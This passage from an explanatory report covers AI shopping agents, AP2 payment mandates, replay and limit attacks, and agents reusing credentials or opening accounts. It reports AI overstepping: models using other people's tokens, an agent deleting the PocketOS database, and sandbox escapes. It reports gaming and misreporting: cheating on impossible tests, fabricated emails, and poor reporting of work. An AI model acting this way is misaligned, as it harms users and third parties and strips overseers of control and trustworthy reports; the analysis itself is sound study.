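When Ana is present, she sees and approves the final cart on the trusted surface, which then produces the two closed mandates. According to the documentation, though, an ordinary checkout could often do the same job.

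The protocol adds more when she is away. The purchase then takes six steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. Ana checks the conditions on the trusted surface, authenticates herself and leaves.
2. The agent assembles a cart, and the shop signs it.
3. The agent's software creates closed mandates for this cart and signs them with the agent's own key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without it.
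4. The credential provider compares the open and closed payment mandates. If the payment meets Ana's conditions, it releases a token.
5. The shop makes the same comparison for the checkout mandates and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If a shop or credential provider can't evaluate one of the conditions, it must treat that condition as failed, and it can ask for Ana to come back and approve the cart herself.

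### The $84 cart and three changed carts

Suppose Ana allows one order of her usual lenses for at most $90 and then goes to work. The agent finds them for $84. Leaving out some fields, her payment mandates would look like this:

```
OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE      Ana's signature
  amount_range            max 9000  USD
  allowed_payees          the lens shop
  reference               hash of the open checkout mandate
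  cnf                     the agent's public key
  exp                     14:30

CLOSED PAYMENT MANDATE    the agent's signature
  transaction_id          hash of the shop's signed cart
  payee                   the lens shop
  payment_amount          8400  USD
  payment_instrument      card ending 4242
```

The amounts are in cents. Because 8400 is below 9000 and the payee is on the list, the credential provider releases a token. The shop separately confirms that the cart contains the right lenses in the right quantity.

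If the shop changes the cart just before payment, the result depends on whether Ana approved the $84 cart herself or left the agent to act under her open mandates.

| New cart | If Ana approved the $84 cart | If the agent acts under open mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Same lenses, now $89 | The hash no longer matches, so she must approve again | Passes, once the agent has signed new closed mandates |
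| Same lenses plus a $5 bottle of cleaning solution, $89 in total | As above | Fails the shop's item check |
| Same lenses, now $95 | As above | Fails the credential provider's amount check |

With open mandates, the price can rise by $6 without anyone consulting Ana, because she agreed to that in advance. But a shop that knew her limit would have a reason to charge exactly $90. AP2 reduces this risk by keeping the limit in the payment mandate, which the shop does not need to check, although a shop that processes its own payments would still see the limit.

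The documentation for version 0.2 is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, then gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. The example for the total budget, a separate condition, is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who assumed the budget was in cents and entered Ana's $90 as 9000 could authorise $9,000.

### Presenting the same mandate twice

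If the connection drops just after Ana's agent submits the order, the agent may get no answer and submit it again, and a shop that doesn't check for duplicates could charge her $84 twice. Someone who found a copy of the request in a log could cause the same double charge on purpose by resending it, which is called replay.

Tying a payment mandate to a checkout hash prevents someone from using Ana's mandate for a different cart, but not from presenting it again for the same cart, because the hash still matches. The documentation of UCP (the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for agent shopping that works with AP2) is therefore only partly right when it says that the hash prevents token replay.

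The agent could also pay twice by putting together another $84 cart and signing a new closed mandate under the same open one. A $90 amount range would allow both payments, which total $168, because it limits each payment separately. AP2 also has a budget condition that limits the total. A $90 budget would stop the second order, but the verifier needs a record of the first payment to apply it.

AP2 forbids the agent to sign a closed mandate that overlaps an earlier one until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one was rejected. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlaps, but don't have to. The binding rule therefore applies only to the shopping agent, which the designers consider a potential attacker. They sensibly suggest enforcing it with ordinary code that controls the agent's signing key and checks each request before signing. If the agent's maker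 builds that code badly, Ana is protected only if one of the other parties chooses to reject the overlap.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, proposed a stricter remedy in February. The team, from eBay, put a verifier between agents and shops, with two checks beyond the usual ones for signature and expiry:

- The verifier computes a hash of the task, agent, shop and permitted action, and compares it with a hash inside the mandate. A mandate for the lens shop then fails at any other shop.
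- Each mandate contains a nonce, a number meant for one use. The verifier records the nonce and accepts the mandate in a single indivisible step, so if two copies arrive at the same moment, only one gets through.

The verifier can delete old nonces, because by then the mandates that contained them have expired. This keeps its memory small.

In a simulation, the verifier blocked every attack, while a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry dates blocked none. The baseline was bound to fail because it had no way to notice a repeat. The more useful findings are that each of the verifier's two checks stops attacks that the other misses, and that verification adds little delay, taking about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. The simulation can't show how often real agents replay mandates. The design also uses up the nonce before the payment goes through, so if the shop's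 system crashed at that point, Ana's agent would need a new mandate to try again.

AP2 0.2 appeared two months later with defences against replay. Its example mandates include a nonce and name the intended recipient, so a verifier that keeps a record of earlier mandates can recognise a copy. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) still lists replay among 48 threats to the new version. It scores replay 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents work together and can present a mandate at the same time. Both scores fall in the paper's medium band, partly because it averages a conventional severity score, 8.9 for replay, with a score for how much the attack depends on agent behaviour, which is only 4.0 in the single-agent case. That second score lowers the average, although Ana would lose the same amount from a double charge however little the agent's reasoning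 contributed to it.

### Limiting the number of payments

A limit on the number of payments can protect the payer when a limit on the amount doesn't. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one alternative recipient for each payment and allows at most one switch. If the correct plan switches the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payment system can't yet verify which plan is current, how much could a hijacked agent send to the wrong people?

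A cap on the total amount going to alternative recipients must be at least 12 units, because the correct plan switches a payment of that size. The other three payments, of 4 units each, also total 12. The agent can therefore pay the 12 units to the old recipient and switch the other three payments, which sends all 24 units to the wrong recipients without exceeding the cap. If the system instead allows only one switch, the agent can misdirect the 12-unit payment and one payment of 4, or 16 units in total.

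Zheng and colleagues prove that no system could keep the worst loss below 16 in this example without blocking a plan that the payer approved. In general, let *q* be the number of switches allowed and *H* the sum of the *q* largest payments. When a switch changes only the recipient, the worst loss under an amount cap is *H* + *K*, where *K* is the largest total, no greater than *H*, that some or all of the remaining payments can make. Under a count limit it is *H* + *S*, where *S* is the sum of the next *q* largest payments. In the example, *H* is 12, *K* is 12 and *S* is 4.

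The gain was smaller in larger batches. With 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could be switched, counting reduced the worst loss by about 16 to 17% on one set of amounts and 10 to 13% on another. In a third test, the reduction was under 3%. The proof also assumes that the payment system has no trustworthy sign of which plan is current, but AP2's rules on overlapping mandates may provide one. For a shopper like Ana, a $90 budget with no limit on the number of orders would let her agent place eighteen orders of $5 each, while "one order, at most $90" would prevent this.

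### When the signed limit is wrong

All these checks compare a purchase with what Ana signed, so they can't detect that she signed the wrong thing. Aviv and colleagues built a test system in which a user asked an agent for one camera at no more than $50. A helper model in the agent was supposed to flag any mandate that exceeded the request, but a software update had made it accept deviations that seemed justified.

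The dishonest shop claimed in its catalogue that a $50 purchase might need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returned a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copied both into the draft, so the draft allowed a payment of up to $80 to anyone. The helper gave no warning. The trusted surface displayed the terms accurately, along with the shop's explanation, and the user approved them. The shop then charged $80 for the camera, with valid signatures and within the approved limit.

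The attack needed several weaknesses at once, including the faulty update and the shop's influence over the price tool. The proposed fix is for ordinary code on the trusted surface to compare the maximum with the user's own figure and reject the maximum if it is higher. This works only if Ana's $90 reaches the trusted surface without passing through a model that could change it, which is not the case if she typed it only into the chat.

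### How much agents actually buy

Agents appear to make few sales, though the evidence is thin. Instant Checkout closed after little use. OpenAI limits ChatGPT Wallet to some US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who are 18 or over and have US-issued cards, and wants to learn from this group before expanding. About eleven months after Google announced AP2, Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment of it, so they built their own test system.

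Some large sellers also refuse purchases by agents. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) names Amazon, Delta and United Airlines. If the lens shop did the same, Ana's dot could still find the lenses and fill in the details, but she would have to place the order herself.

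## When do agents use credentials they were not given for the task?

Suppose an agent is placing an order for Ana at a lens shop while she is at work, and its session expires. It can stop and ask her to sign in again, but her inbox, files and connected apps may contain passwords and tokens that would let it finish the order. Using one of them without her permission is credential reuse. The shop accepts the login as normal, so Ana may find out only from her card statement.

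### Four kinds of credential reuse

| Kind of reuse | In Ana's order | Why the service accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The same password on another site | The lens shop is out of stock, so the agent tries Ana's password for it at a rival shop | She uses the same password there |
| A token used for another purpose | Ana connected her pharmacy so that the agent could read her prescription, and the agent orders the lenses there | The token's scope happens to include orders |
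| Someone else's credential | The agent finds her brother's lens shop password in an old email and orders through his account | The password is correct, and the shop sees only her brother |
| An old grant used against the current instruction | In March Ana let the agent order from the lens shop. Today she asks it only to compare prices, and it places an order | Nobody has revoked the March grant |

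Even a failed login attempt can expose a password. If Ana uses a different password at the rival shop, the agent can't get in, but it has now sent that shop her lens shop password. A password manager prevents this by checking the site's address before it fills in a password, as long as the agent never learns the password.

Ana's brother hasn't agreed to let the agent use his account, and Ana can't agree for him by approving the login. The shop might also charge his card and send lenses made to his prescription.

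Credential reuse is harder to recognise when the person granted the access for an earlier task, because the credential is still for the correct person and shop, and only the instruction has changed. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) traces the problem to OAuth grants, which stay the same when the person asks for something different.

### Two tokens at Anthropic

Some of the best-documented cases come from Anthropic's own staff, who used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in their daily work before its release in February 2026 and submitted hundreds of observations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two occasions when the model used a token it had not been given for the task.

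One employee asked the model to submit a proposed code change on GitHub, where programmers share code. The model had no login there, but instead of asking the employee to sign in, it searched an internal system, found a GitHub access token that someone had misplaced, and used it. Anthropic says the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user. GitHub's records would normally point to the token's owner, who had nothing to do with the request.

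In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running. It used the token to post its question to a question-answering bot in a public channel, from the account of the employee it was working for. This use was easier to justify than in the first case, because the token belonged to that employee and Anthropic had intentionally given the model broad permissions on the computer. But those permissions didn't obviously cover posting publicly under the employee's name.

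Anthropic also had an older model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It found occasional further cases in which Opus 4.6 searched aggressively for authentication tokens, and some in which it switched to overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed, but nothing more serious. These cases show that the behaviour occurs in ordinary office work, but Anthropic does not report how often.

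### Tests with impossible tasks

Anthropic built a test to compare models in which the model operates a computer through windows and buttons, as Ana's agent would on the lens shop's website. Researchers altered each task so the intended solution couldn't work, and planted an opportunity that the user would obviously not want the model to take, such as credentials that would get it past a login page. A well-behaved model would report the problem or ask the user what to do.

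Opus 4.6 took the planted opportunities slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it was more likely than earlier models to get around the problem in some other way without asking, which Anthropic calls over-eagerness. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes made up the email and sent it. In another task, it was supposed to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, so it created the repository and an issue to tag.

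Ana needs different protections against an agent that uses someone else's password and one that guesses missing information. Suppose her prescription at the lens shop has expired. Hiding her brother's password would keep the agent out of his account, but the agent could still guess a lens power and place the order using only the access Ana gave it.

Anthropic ran the test with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Some encouraged over-eager behaviour and others discouraged it. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 kept working around obstacles even when the prompt told it not to.

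Instructions worked better in a related test that gave models impossible programming problems. A model could either give up or cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. The table shows the share of problems on which each model cheated.

| Model | With minimal instructions | When told to report an impossible task instead of cheating |
|---|---|---|
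| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

The instruction more than halved Opus 4.6's cheating rate, but the model still cheated on almost a quarter of the problems. Anthropic suggests that the two settings may differ because its standard training is probably less effective when a model operates a graphical interface. It based this conclusion on a separate pilot, which found some kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in text conversations. If Anthropic is right, the training is also less effective for agents that shop through a browser.

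### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an agent running Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The founder described the events the next day, while he was still helping customers reconstruct their bookings.

According to Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the coding tool Cursor, working in PocketOS's staging environment (a copy of the system for testing), when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or block of storage, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

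The agent needed a Railway token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every kind of request, including deletions. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their reservations. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered all the data.

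When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Many news reports quoted this "confession", but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, and the explanation may not reflect the action's actual cause.

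The answer shows that the model had received the rules. One prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command. The agent arguably stayed within the rule's wording but ignored its obvious purpose.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios and found it more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5 about risky actions, including wiping data volumes. A better average score doesn't rule out rare, harmful failures like the one at PocketOS.

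### The model, the token or the operator?

The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Claude didn't go rogue. Permissions did* calls the model "incidental" and argues that an inexperienced intern or an exhausted developer with the same token could have caused the same loss. It says a narrower or short-lived token would have prevented the loss. Auth0 likewise blames the way companies give software access. Both have a stake in this explanation, because Auth0 sells products that address the problem and the alliance represents the identity-security field.

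They are right that the agent couldn't have done the damage without the token. Their argument explains less well why the agent went looking for one. The alliance itself points out that nobody gave the agent the token and that it gained the extra rights by searching files. An intern asked to fix a testing problem would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and then delete a volume without telling anyone.

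Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and postpones the question of how much the model was to blame. He writes that Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and that he was using an expensive flagship model with explicit safety rules. He concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice and that the service has to enforce the limits.

He also says that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and an environment within it. The PocketOS token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

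Abdelwahab's list doesn't fully address the complaint. The tokens on it are limited by where they work, and he describes none that permits only one kind of action, such as changing domains. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete its database. Railway did offer more detailed permissions through OAuth, but designed that route for outside apps.

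PocketOS made mistakes too. It left a powerful, long-lived token where its agent could read it, and it depended on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted along with the volume. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

Railway had also documented that deletions through its programming interface were permanent, but that warning can't protect a customer whose agent acts without reading it. A Railway employee quoted the warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's loss on 13 April, and explained that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the website's dashboard.

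Each of these failures contributed to the loss, but Railway was in the best position to protect everyone at once. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. This delay protects data even if a customer is careless and an agent deletes a volume it shouldn't. Tom's Hardware interpreted the company's earlier post as accepting some of the blame.

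But it doesn't stop an agent from picking up a token meant for something else. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only for agents that stay on the approved connection, and the PocketOS agent used a token from a file.

A shop that lets Ana cancel an order within an hour offers similar protection. She would get her $84 back, but cancelling wouldn't undo a login to her brother's account.

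### Newer Claude models

Anthropic's later tests measure something close to credential reuse. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios. A model could solve most of these only by leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each one used credentials or files that lay outside it:

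- Claude Mythos 5: 39%
- Claude Mythos 5.1: 21%
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 5.1%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 3.3%
- Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1%

Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic restricts Mythos to approved organisations.

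The figures don't predict how often Ana's agent would use a password it wasn't given for the task. They cover other files as well as credentials, and they come from tasks designed to elicit misuse, whereas most online orders can be completed legitimately.

A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites a separate audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness improved the model's behaviour, or by how much.

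Test awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the same audit, the test-awareness figures for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were almost identical, at 35% and 36%, but in the sandbox Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files about six times as often as Opus 5.5. This comparison is rough because the audit and the sandbox test used different scenarios.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

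When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, awareness of being tested limits what such evaluations can show. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, now gives models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they overstep.

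By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. A model might keep to its limits in everyday coding and still overstep them in a security exercise. Ana's order is more like everyday coding, but neither test involved shopping.

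The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on OpenAI's own measures. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

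Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, and in some cases turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done. For Ana, both faults together would be worse than either alone, because if an agent ordered through her brother's account and told her only "Your lenses are on the way", she would have no chance to correct it.

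Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played the decision down a day later. He said the model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. None of these accounts includes a failure rate or details of whether the outside services involved anyone's credentials, so it is hard to judge whether Altman's description or Jain's is more accurate. OpenAI launched its dots the day Altman spoke, running on the older GPT-6 Astra.

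### Why agents overreach

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. The trade-off fits a common explanation of overreach, that developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks.

Suppose a training exercise gives an agent 1 point for completing an order and 0.3 points for stopping to ask when a login fails. The agent can complete the order with someone else's login, but the grader detects this one time in five and deducts 2 points. Using that login then earns 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 points on average, twice as much as asking. Asking scores higher only if the grader detects more than 35% of cases. An agent trained this way could learn to use other people's logins even if nobody intended it.

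Anthropic's review of Opus 4.6's training supports this explanation over a more sinister one. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected goals. The GitHub and Slack cases are similar, since in both the agent used the token for the job the employee had assigned.

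However, the trade-off doesn't seem to be fixed. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, yet in the sandbox it used outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5 did. OpenAI still planned to investigate what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. Rewarding the model for finishing tasks is a plausible cause, but this has not been established.

Ambiguous permission explains only some of these cases. It fits the Slack message, where the model had broad permissions and nobody had told it what the limits were. It may have contributed at PocketOS, where the rule the agent quoted mentioned only git commands. It doesn't fit the GitHub case, where the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else. Results on the impossible tasks were also mixed. Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating on the programming tasks but didn't stop Opus 4.6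 from overstepping on the computer tasks.

In all three incidents someone had also left a working credential within the agent's reach. The Identity Defined Security Alliance advises companies to assume that an agent will eventually use any secret it can read. An agent with wide access to files gradually gains the rights that every password and token in them grants, even if each of its official permissions is narrow. But availability alone doesn't explain why agents use these credentials, since all the models in Anthropic's sandbox had the same opportunity and their rates of taking it ranged from 3.1% to 39%.

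The best explanation for why an agent looks for another way in therefore seems to be that training rewards it for finishing tasks. How much harm it can do depends on which credentials it can reach. Ana can't change how a company trains its model, but she can delete her brother's email and move her "logins" note somewhere the agent can't read. That protects her whichever model she uses. It doesn't affect the March grant at the lens shop, because the agent needs that access for the order. An agent that finds no usable login might also open a new account instead.

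## Why do agents open new accounts instead of using existing ones?

To get into Ana's existing account at the lens shop, an agent needs something that only she should have, such as her password or the phone that receives her login codes. It can usually open a new account with just a name, a working email address and a password it makes up. Shops keep their sign-up forms short because long ones drive customers away. Signing up is often the easiest way to continue for an agent that can't get into the old account or doesn't know about it.

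Opening an account is acceptable if Ana asked for one or approved it. It becomes unauthorised account creation when she asked only for lenses and the agent opened a second customer account at a shop where she already had one.

### Six possible reasons

Reported cases support some of the likely reasons. The others are inferences from how logins and agents work.

| Possible reason | Documented or inferred | What supports it |
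|---|---|---|
| Nobody gave the agent a login | Documented in a cybersecurity test, inferred for shopping | A model registered accounts to continue its task |
| The existing account has a second factor | Inferred | The login code goes to the person, while a new account's code goes to whatever address the agent enters |
| The agent doesn't know that the account exists | Inferred | The files and logins it can see may contain no trace of the account |
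| The agent has its own mailbox | Documented as a means, inferred as a reason | Some owners give their agents an address, and most sign-ups require one |
| Its instructions were to finish without asking | Inferred, with one related case | A student told his agent to join unspecified platforms, and it joined a dating site |
| Its designers or owner wanted it kept apart | Documented | Some agents work under accounts that their owners set up for them |

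Agents often lack a login they need. Lane (2026), in *Cloudflare Hands You a Token*, complains that companies promote agents but still make a human open a browser, log in and click a button before an agent can get a credential. An agent without a login can ask its owner to log in, look for another credential, or sign up. When Claude Opus 4.6 had no GitHub login, it searched for a credential and used a token that belonged to someone else. An agent that finds no token but can receive email is probably more likely to sign up.

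A second factor could also lead an agent to open a new account, even if it has the right password. Suppose the shop sends a six-digit code to Ana's phone while she is in a meeting. The agent can't use her existing account until she answers, but the second factor doesn't stop it from opening a new one with an email address it controls, where the code would arrive within seconds.

Whether the agent knows about the account depends partly on how Ana phrases her request. The agent can infer an earlier order from "Reorder my lenses" but not from "Get me contact lenses from this shop." If she originally joined through a "Sign in with Google" button, her password manager may have no login for the shop, and an agent that searched there could reasonably conclude that she was a new customer. Many shops' sign-up forms would report the existing account if the agent entered Ana's usual email address, but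 not if it entered its own address.

If an agent has been told to finish without asking, the user loses another chance to catch the mistake. An agent that finds no account at the lens shop might create one, as Opus 4.6 sometimes created the missing repository in Anthropic's tests.

OpenAI said on 2 December that dots had become less likely to ask again for permission a person has already given, while still checking before important actions. This spares Ana some repeated questions, but a dot has to judge whether "Reorder my lenses" includes permission to register her as a customer.

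### A dating profile for Jack Luo

*When machines do the flirting*, a February 2026 AFP report published in The Straits Times, describes the best-known case of an agent opening an unexpected account. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, and other platforms. The agent also created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and started screening potential dates.

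Luo told AFP that he was looking for love but that the profile didn't show who he really was. The agent had described him as someone who would build a friend a custom AI tool and then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

Luo's instruction arguably covered the dating site, because "other platforms" could include any platform. But a dating profile publicly describes a person's private life, and few people would expect an agent to write one without asking. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that it is hard to establish whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user told it to. Luo's case falls somewhere between the two, since he gave the agent permission to join platforms without saying which ones.

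AFP's report doesn't mention an earlier MoltMatch profile, so the agent probably wasn't choosing a new account over an existing one. The report also leaves out how the agent signed up, so it is unclear whether it used its own mailbox or an account Luo had already connected.

Another profile on the site used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw in an AI-generated summary. Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos, since the site only lets agents swipe, match, message and tip. Chun's explanation is more convincing because it takes account of what agents can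 do on the site. If he is right, a person impersonated Chong, and the profile isn't an example of an agent opening an account on its own initiative.

### A bot account and a token

Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly created a GitHub bot account. This is the closest of the reported cases to Ana's, because a developer who uses Claude Code normally has a GitHub account already. How serious it was depends on whether the developer wanted a separate account, as many do. GitHub's terms have long allowed a person to set up a "machine account" and take responsibility for it, but they prohibit automated registration, so a person should complete the sign-up even when the developer wants a bot account.

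Agent Lee, an assistant in the dashboard of Cloudflare, which handles traffic and security for websites, reportedly created a credential for itself, an API token, rather than an account. Cloudflare says customers can tell the assistant to add a DNS record, which connects a web address to a server, or to switch a site to encrypted connections.

A token like this belongs to the customer's existing account, but like a new account, it can outlast the task. The human login that annoys Lane also gives the customer a chance to decide whether software should have lasting access. An assistant already working in a signed-in dashboard could create the token without the customer making that decision. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for agent developers, recommends asking the user immediately before changing persistent access such as API keys.

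Ana's agent could do something similar at the lens shop by using her open session to add its own passkey to her account. The shop would have no new customer in its records, and Ana would notice nothing unusual on her card statement. But the agent could sign in again after she had signed it out.

Anthropic's review of its 2026 test incidents describes a model that registered email and package-site accounts to continue its task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that created fake online identities during the institute's testing. Both cases occurred in cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off.

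### Ana's order through a new account

Suppose Ana's agent can't complete two-factor authentication for her contact lens account and opens a new one for her with its own email address. The new account has no prescription on file, so the agent has to supply one. In the US, a seller must have a copy of the prescription or verify it with the eye doctor before shipping lenses, and the doctor has eight business hours to respond. Ana, who is down to her last pair, may wait a day longer than with her old account. The agent might also search her email or health records for the lens power, which it wouldn't have needed to do with the old account.

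The new account also changes the price. Suppose Ana's usual $84 includes a $14 discount for returning customers. Without it, the order comes to $98, which is over her limit. A 15% coupon for first orders would reduce that to $83.30, which is 70 cents less than her usual total. An agent that compares totals could therefore have a reason to open a new account even when it has a working login, though this is also an inference. Shops usually reserve these coupons for people who have never bought from them, so the agent would be misrepresenting Ana as a new customer.

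To complete the sign-up, the agent ticks a box that accepts the shop's terms in Ana's name. OpenAI's terms of use, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' terms, require anyone who creates an account for another person to have the authority to accept the terms on that person's behalf. If the lens shop had a similar clause, the agent would need Ana's authority to accept a contract she has never seen. Whether its click would bind her is a separate legal question.

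The shop now has two copies of Ana's name, address and prescription, and perhaps of her card. The agent's mailbox also has the order confirmation. A data breach at either place could expose this information. The duplicate account could also lead to a wrong order. If Ana's eyesight changes next year, she will update the prescription in the account she knows about, and an agent that reorders from the other account could buy lenses with the old power.

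She may also be unable to get into the new account. If she clicks "Forgot password?", the reset link goes to the agent's mailbox. Customer support may refuse to help because her address doesn't match the one on file. If she stops paying for the agent and the company closes its mailbox, the account could stay open with her card saved in it and no way for her to recover it.

Disconnecting the agent doesn't close the account either. The agent may lose its access, but the shop still has a customer. Ana would do best to clean up in this order:

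1. She changes the account's email and recovery addresses to her own while the agent's mailbox still works.
2. She changes the password and signs out every device.
3. She removes the card and cancels any subscription or marketing email.
4. Once the lenses have arrived and she is sure she won't return them, she asks the shop to delete the account or merge it with her old one.

If she disconnects the agent first, she may find that she can't complete the first step.

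### The case for separate accounts

Despite these problems, many people who work with agents recommend giving them their own accounts. Kilo's *How I Claw* describes ScuttleBot, an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts on GitHub, GitLab and Telegram. On GitLab it can change only certain repositories, most of which hold things like the owner's website rather than software. ScuttleBot prepares a change, automated tests check it, and the owner comments on it and decides whether to accept it.

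A separate account makes it clear whether the agent or its owner did something. The blogger nibzard warns that without one, an agent with permission to run commands can end up with permission to post publicly as its owner. He recommends a dedicated GitHub account, such as "nibzard-bot", with its own signing key and a token with narrower permissions, so that readers can see which comments and proposed changes came from the bot.

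Separate accounts also make access easier to withdraw. Identity Automation, which sells identity software, proposes that every agent in an organisation have a human sponsor and its own credentials. The organisation can then cut off the agent without locking out the sponsor, and the sponsor is told what the agent does. Ana could likewise close the agent's account after delivery and leave her own unchanged.

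A separate account also exposes less of the owner's data. According to *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, by the security and network company Akamai, most OpenClaw agents inherit all the rights of the person who started them. Akamai recommends dedicated accounts with narrow, temporary permissions. 1Password describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop, became alarmed at how much it could reach, and moved it to a separate Mac mini. The customer gave it its own email address and password vault, "as if it were a new hire".

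This advice is sound for the settings it describes, though much of it comes from companies with products to sell. An office or a code repository already has ways to give a new member limited rights, but the lens shop offers only customer accounts. An agent with its own account there can't look through Ana's old orders, which is an improvement, but it still needs her name, address, prescription and some way to pay. In the shop's records, the agent looks like any other customer.

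In the examples from Kilo and 1Password, the owner chose the separation and knew about the accounts. An agent that signs up without asking creates the same separation, but an owner like Ana can't supervise the new account or withdraw the agent's access to it if she doesn't know it exists.

The number of accounts could also become a problem. nibzard asks what happens when one person has thousands of agents, and suggests that platforms should label what agents create and let people filter it. On a smaller scale, if every customer's agent registered separately with a lens shop, the shop would have to work out which accounts belonged to the same person before it could apply a discount or notice a duplicate order.

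Each dot has its own computer, which keeps its work separate from Ana's laptop. But if the dot signs in to the lens shop with her saved login, the shop can't distinguish its activity from hers.

### Three kinds of account for one agent

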